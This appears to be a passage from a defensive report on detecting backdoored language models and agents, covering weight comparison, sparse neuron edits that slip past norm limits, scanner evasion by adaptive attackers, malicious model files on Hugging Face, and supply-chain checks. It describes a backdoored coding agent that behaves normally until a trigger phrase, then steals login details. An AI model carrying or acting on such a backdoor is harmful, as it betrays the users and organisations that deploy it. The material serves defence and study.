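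An inspector who has the original weights can compare more directly. Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that changing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining, can give an AI agent a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify such edits by examining the weights. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection still requires the original for comparison. These edits make large changes to a few weight vectors, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly.

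The total size of an update can hide this difference, so the inspector has to look at how the change is distributed across the weight vectors. If fine-tuning changes each of 10,000 weight vectors by 0.01, the norm of the update (the square root of the sum of squares) is 1. An attacker who changes only eight vectors by 0.35 each gets almost the same norm. A limit on the norm would let both updates through, and a requirement to prove that the update is sparse would be easier to meet with the attacker's update than with the fine-tuning.

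A broad change isn't proof of innocence, because training on poisoned data also alters weights throughout the model.

LoRA adapters are convenient to inspect because they contain only the changes to the base model. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, announced a two-stage pre-deployment check for backdoored adapters. Inspectors should ask for detection and false-alarm rates on adapters that an informed attacker has tried to disguise, because Dahlem and Vieira's harmful adapter, described earlier, passed limits on size, rank and sparsity that a legitimate one would also meet.

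### How a clean scan differs from a certificate

A certificate covers every input in its region, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Within that region, reading the verifier's source code doesn't help an attacker. A scanner's detection rate, by contrast, depends on which backdoors were used to test it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls such evidence "distribution-bounded" and concludes that the trigger scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues can't certify a large frontier model.

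Suppose 1% of the models in some collection have a backdoor just like those in that scanner's main test. The scanner misses 12% of them, so if it raises no false alarms, a clean result usefully lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. But attackers can download a published scanner and adjust their backdoors until the model passes, and the 12% miss rate no longer applies to those backdoors. Khilar's results show how far a detection rate can fall, and the theorems in the previous section show that some backdoors evade every efficient test.

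False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Hugging Face hosts about 3.27 million public model repositories, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 1,000 would produce over 3,000 false alarms across the site. Researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that.

The certificate offers stronger evidence, but only within a narrow scope. An inspector can get a proof that covers slight changes to one image given to a small transformer. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a language model today can get only weaker evidence about the model as a whole.

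### Supply-chain findings from October and November 2026

A language model file can be harmful even if its weights contain no backdoor. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) attributes the models to two attackers. The harmful parts of the files were outside the weights, so a scanner that examined only the weights would have missed them.

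Five is a lower limit, because the scan looked for particular kinds of hidden content and couldn't count backdoors trained into weights. One of the attackers switched on the harmful part days after uploading the files. Inspecting the first version would not have covered the second, so users need to record the hash of the version they inspected.

Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction between malware in a model's files, which conventional security tools can look for, and behaviour that the model has learned. Learned backdoors are cheap to make. In October, *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* (slabb, 2026) reported that the security company ProjectDiscovery had backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for less than $50. The model behaved normally as a coding agent until it received a trigger phrase, then stole login details.

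Microsoft's November work shows that an attack can happen at several points. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Integrity checks don't help against a poisoned dataset, because the company that trains on it produces and signs the backdoored model itself. Planting the backdoor that changes fewer than ten neurons requires access to the stored weights, which an intruder could get through a compromised account or development system. Microsoft had not seen attackers use that technique.

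These findings support a wider set of checks than a scan of the weights:

- **Inspect the whole package.** Check every file for malware and unexpected content, including the template that formats conversations.
- **Trace the origin of the model and its training data.** Keep the original weights and compare each new checkpoint with its declared base model, both before deployment and after every update.
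- **Test for hidden triggers.** Run realistic tasks while varying details such as the date, and have a capable AI agent audit the weights. Neither test can rule out a backdoor.
- **Limit what the model can do.** Give an agent only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated environment, restrict its network access, and require a person to approve high-impact actions.

Pogorelec attributes most of these recommendations to Microsoft. The last one doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor, because an agent that can't reach the internet or read the company's passwords can't send those passwords to an attacker, even if every scanner missed the trigger.
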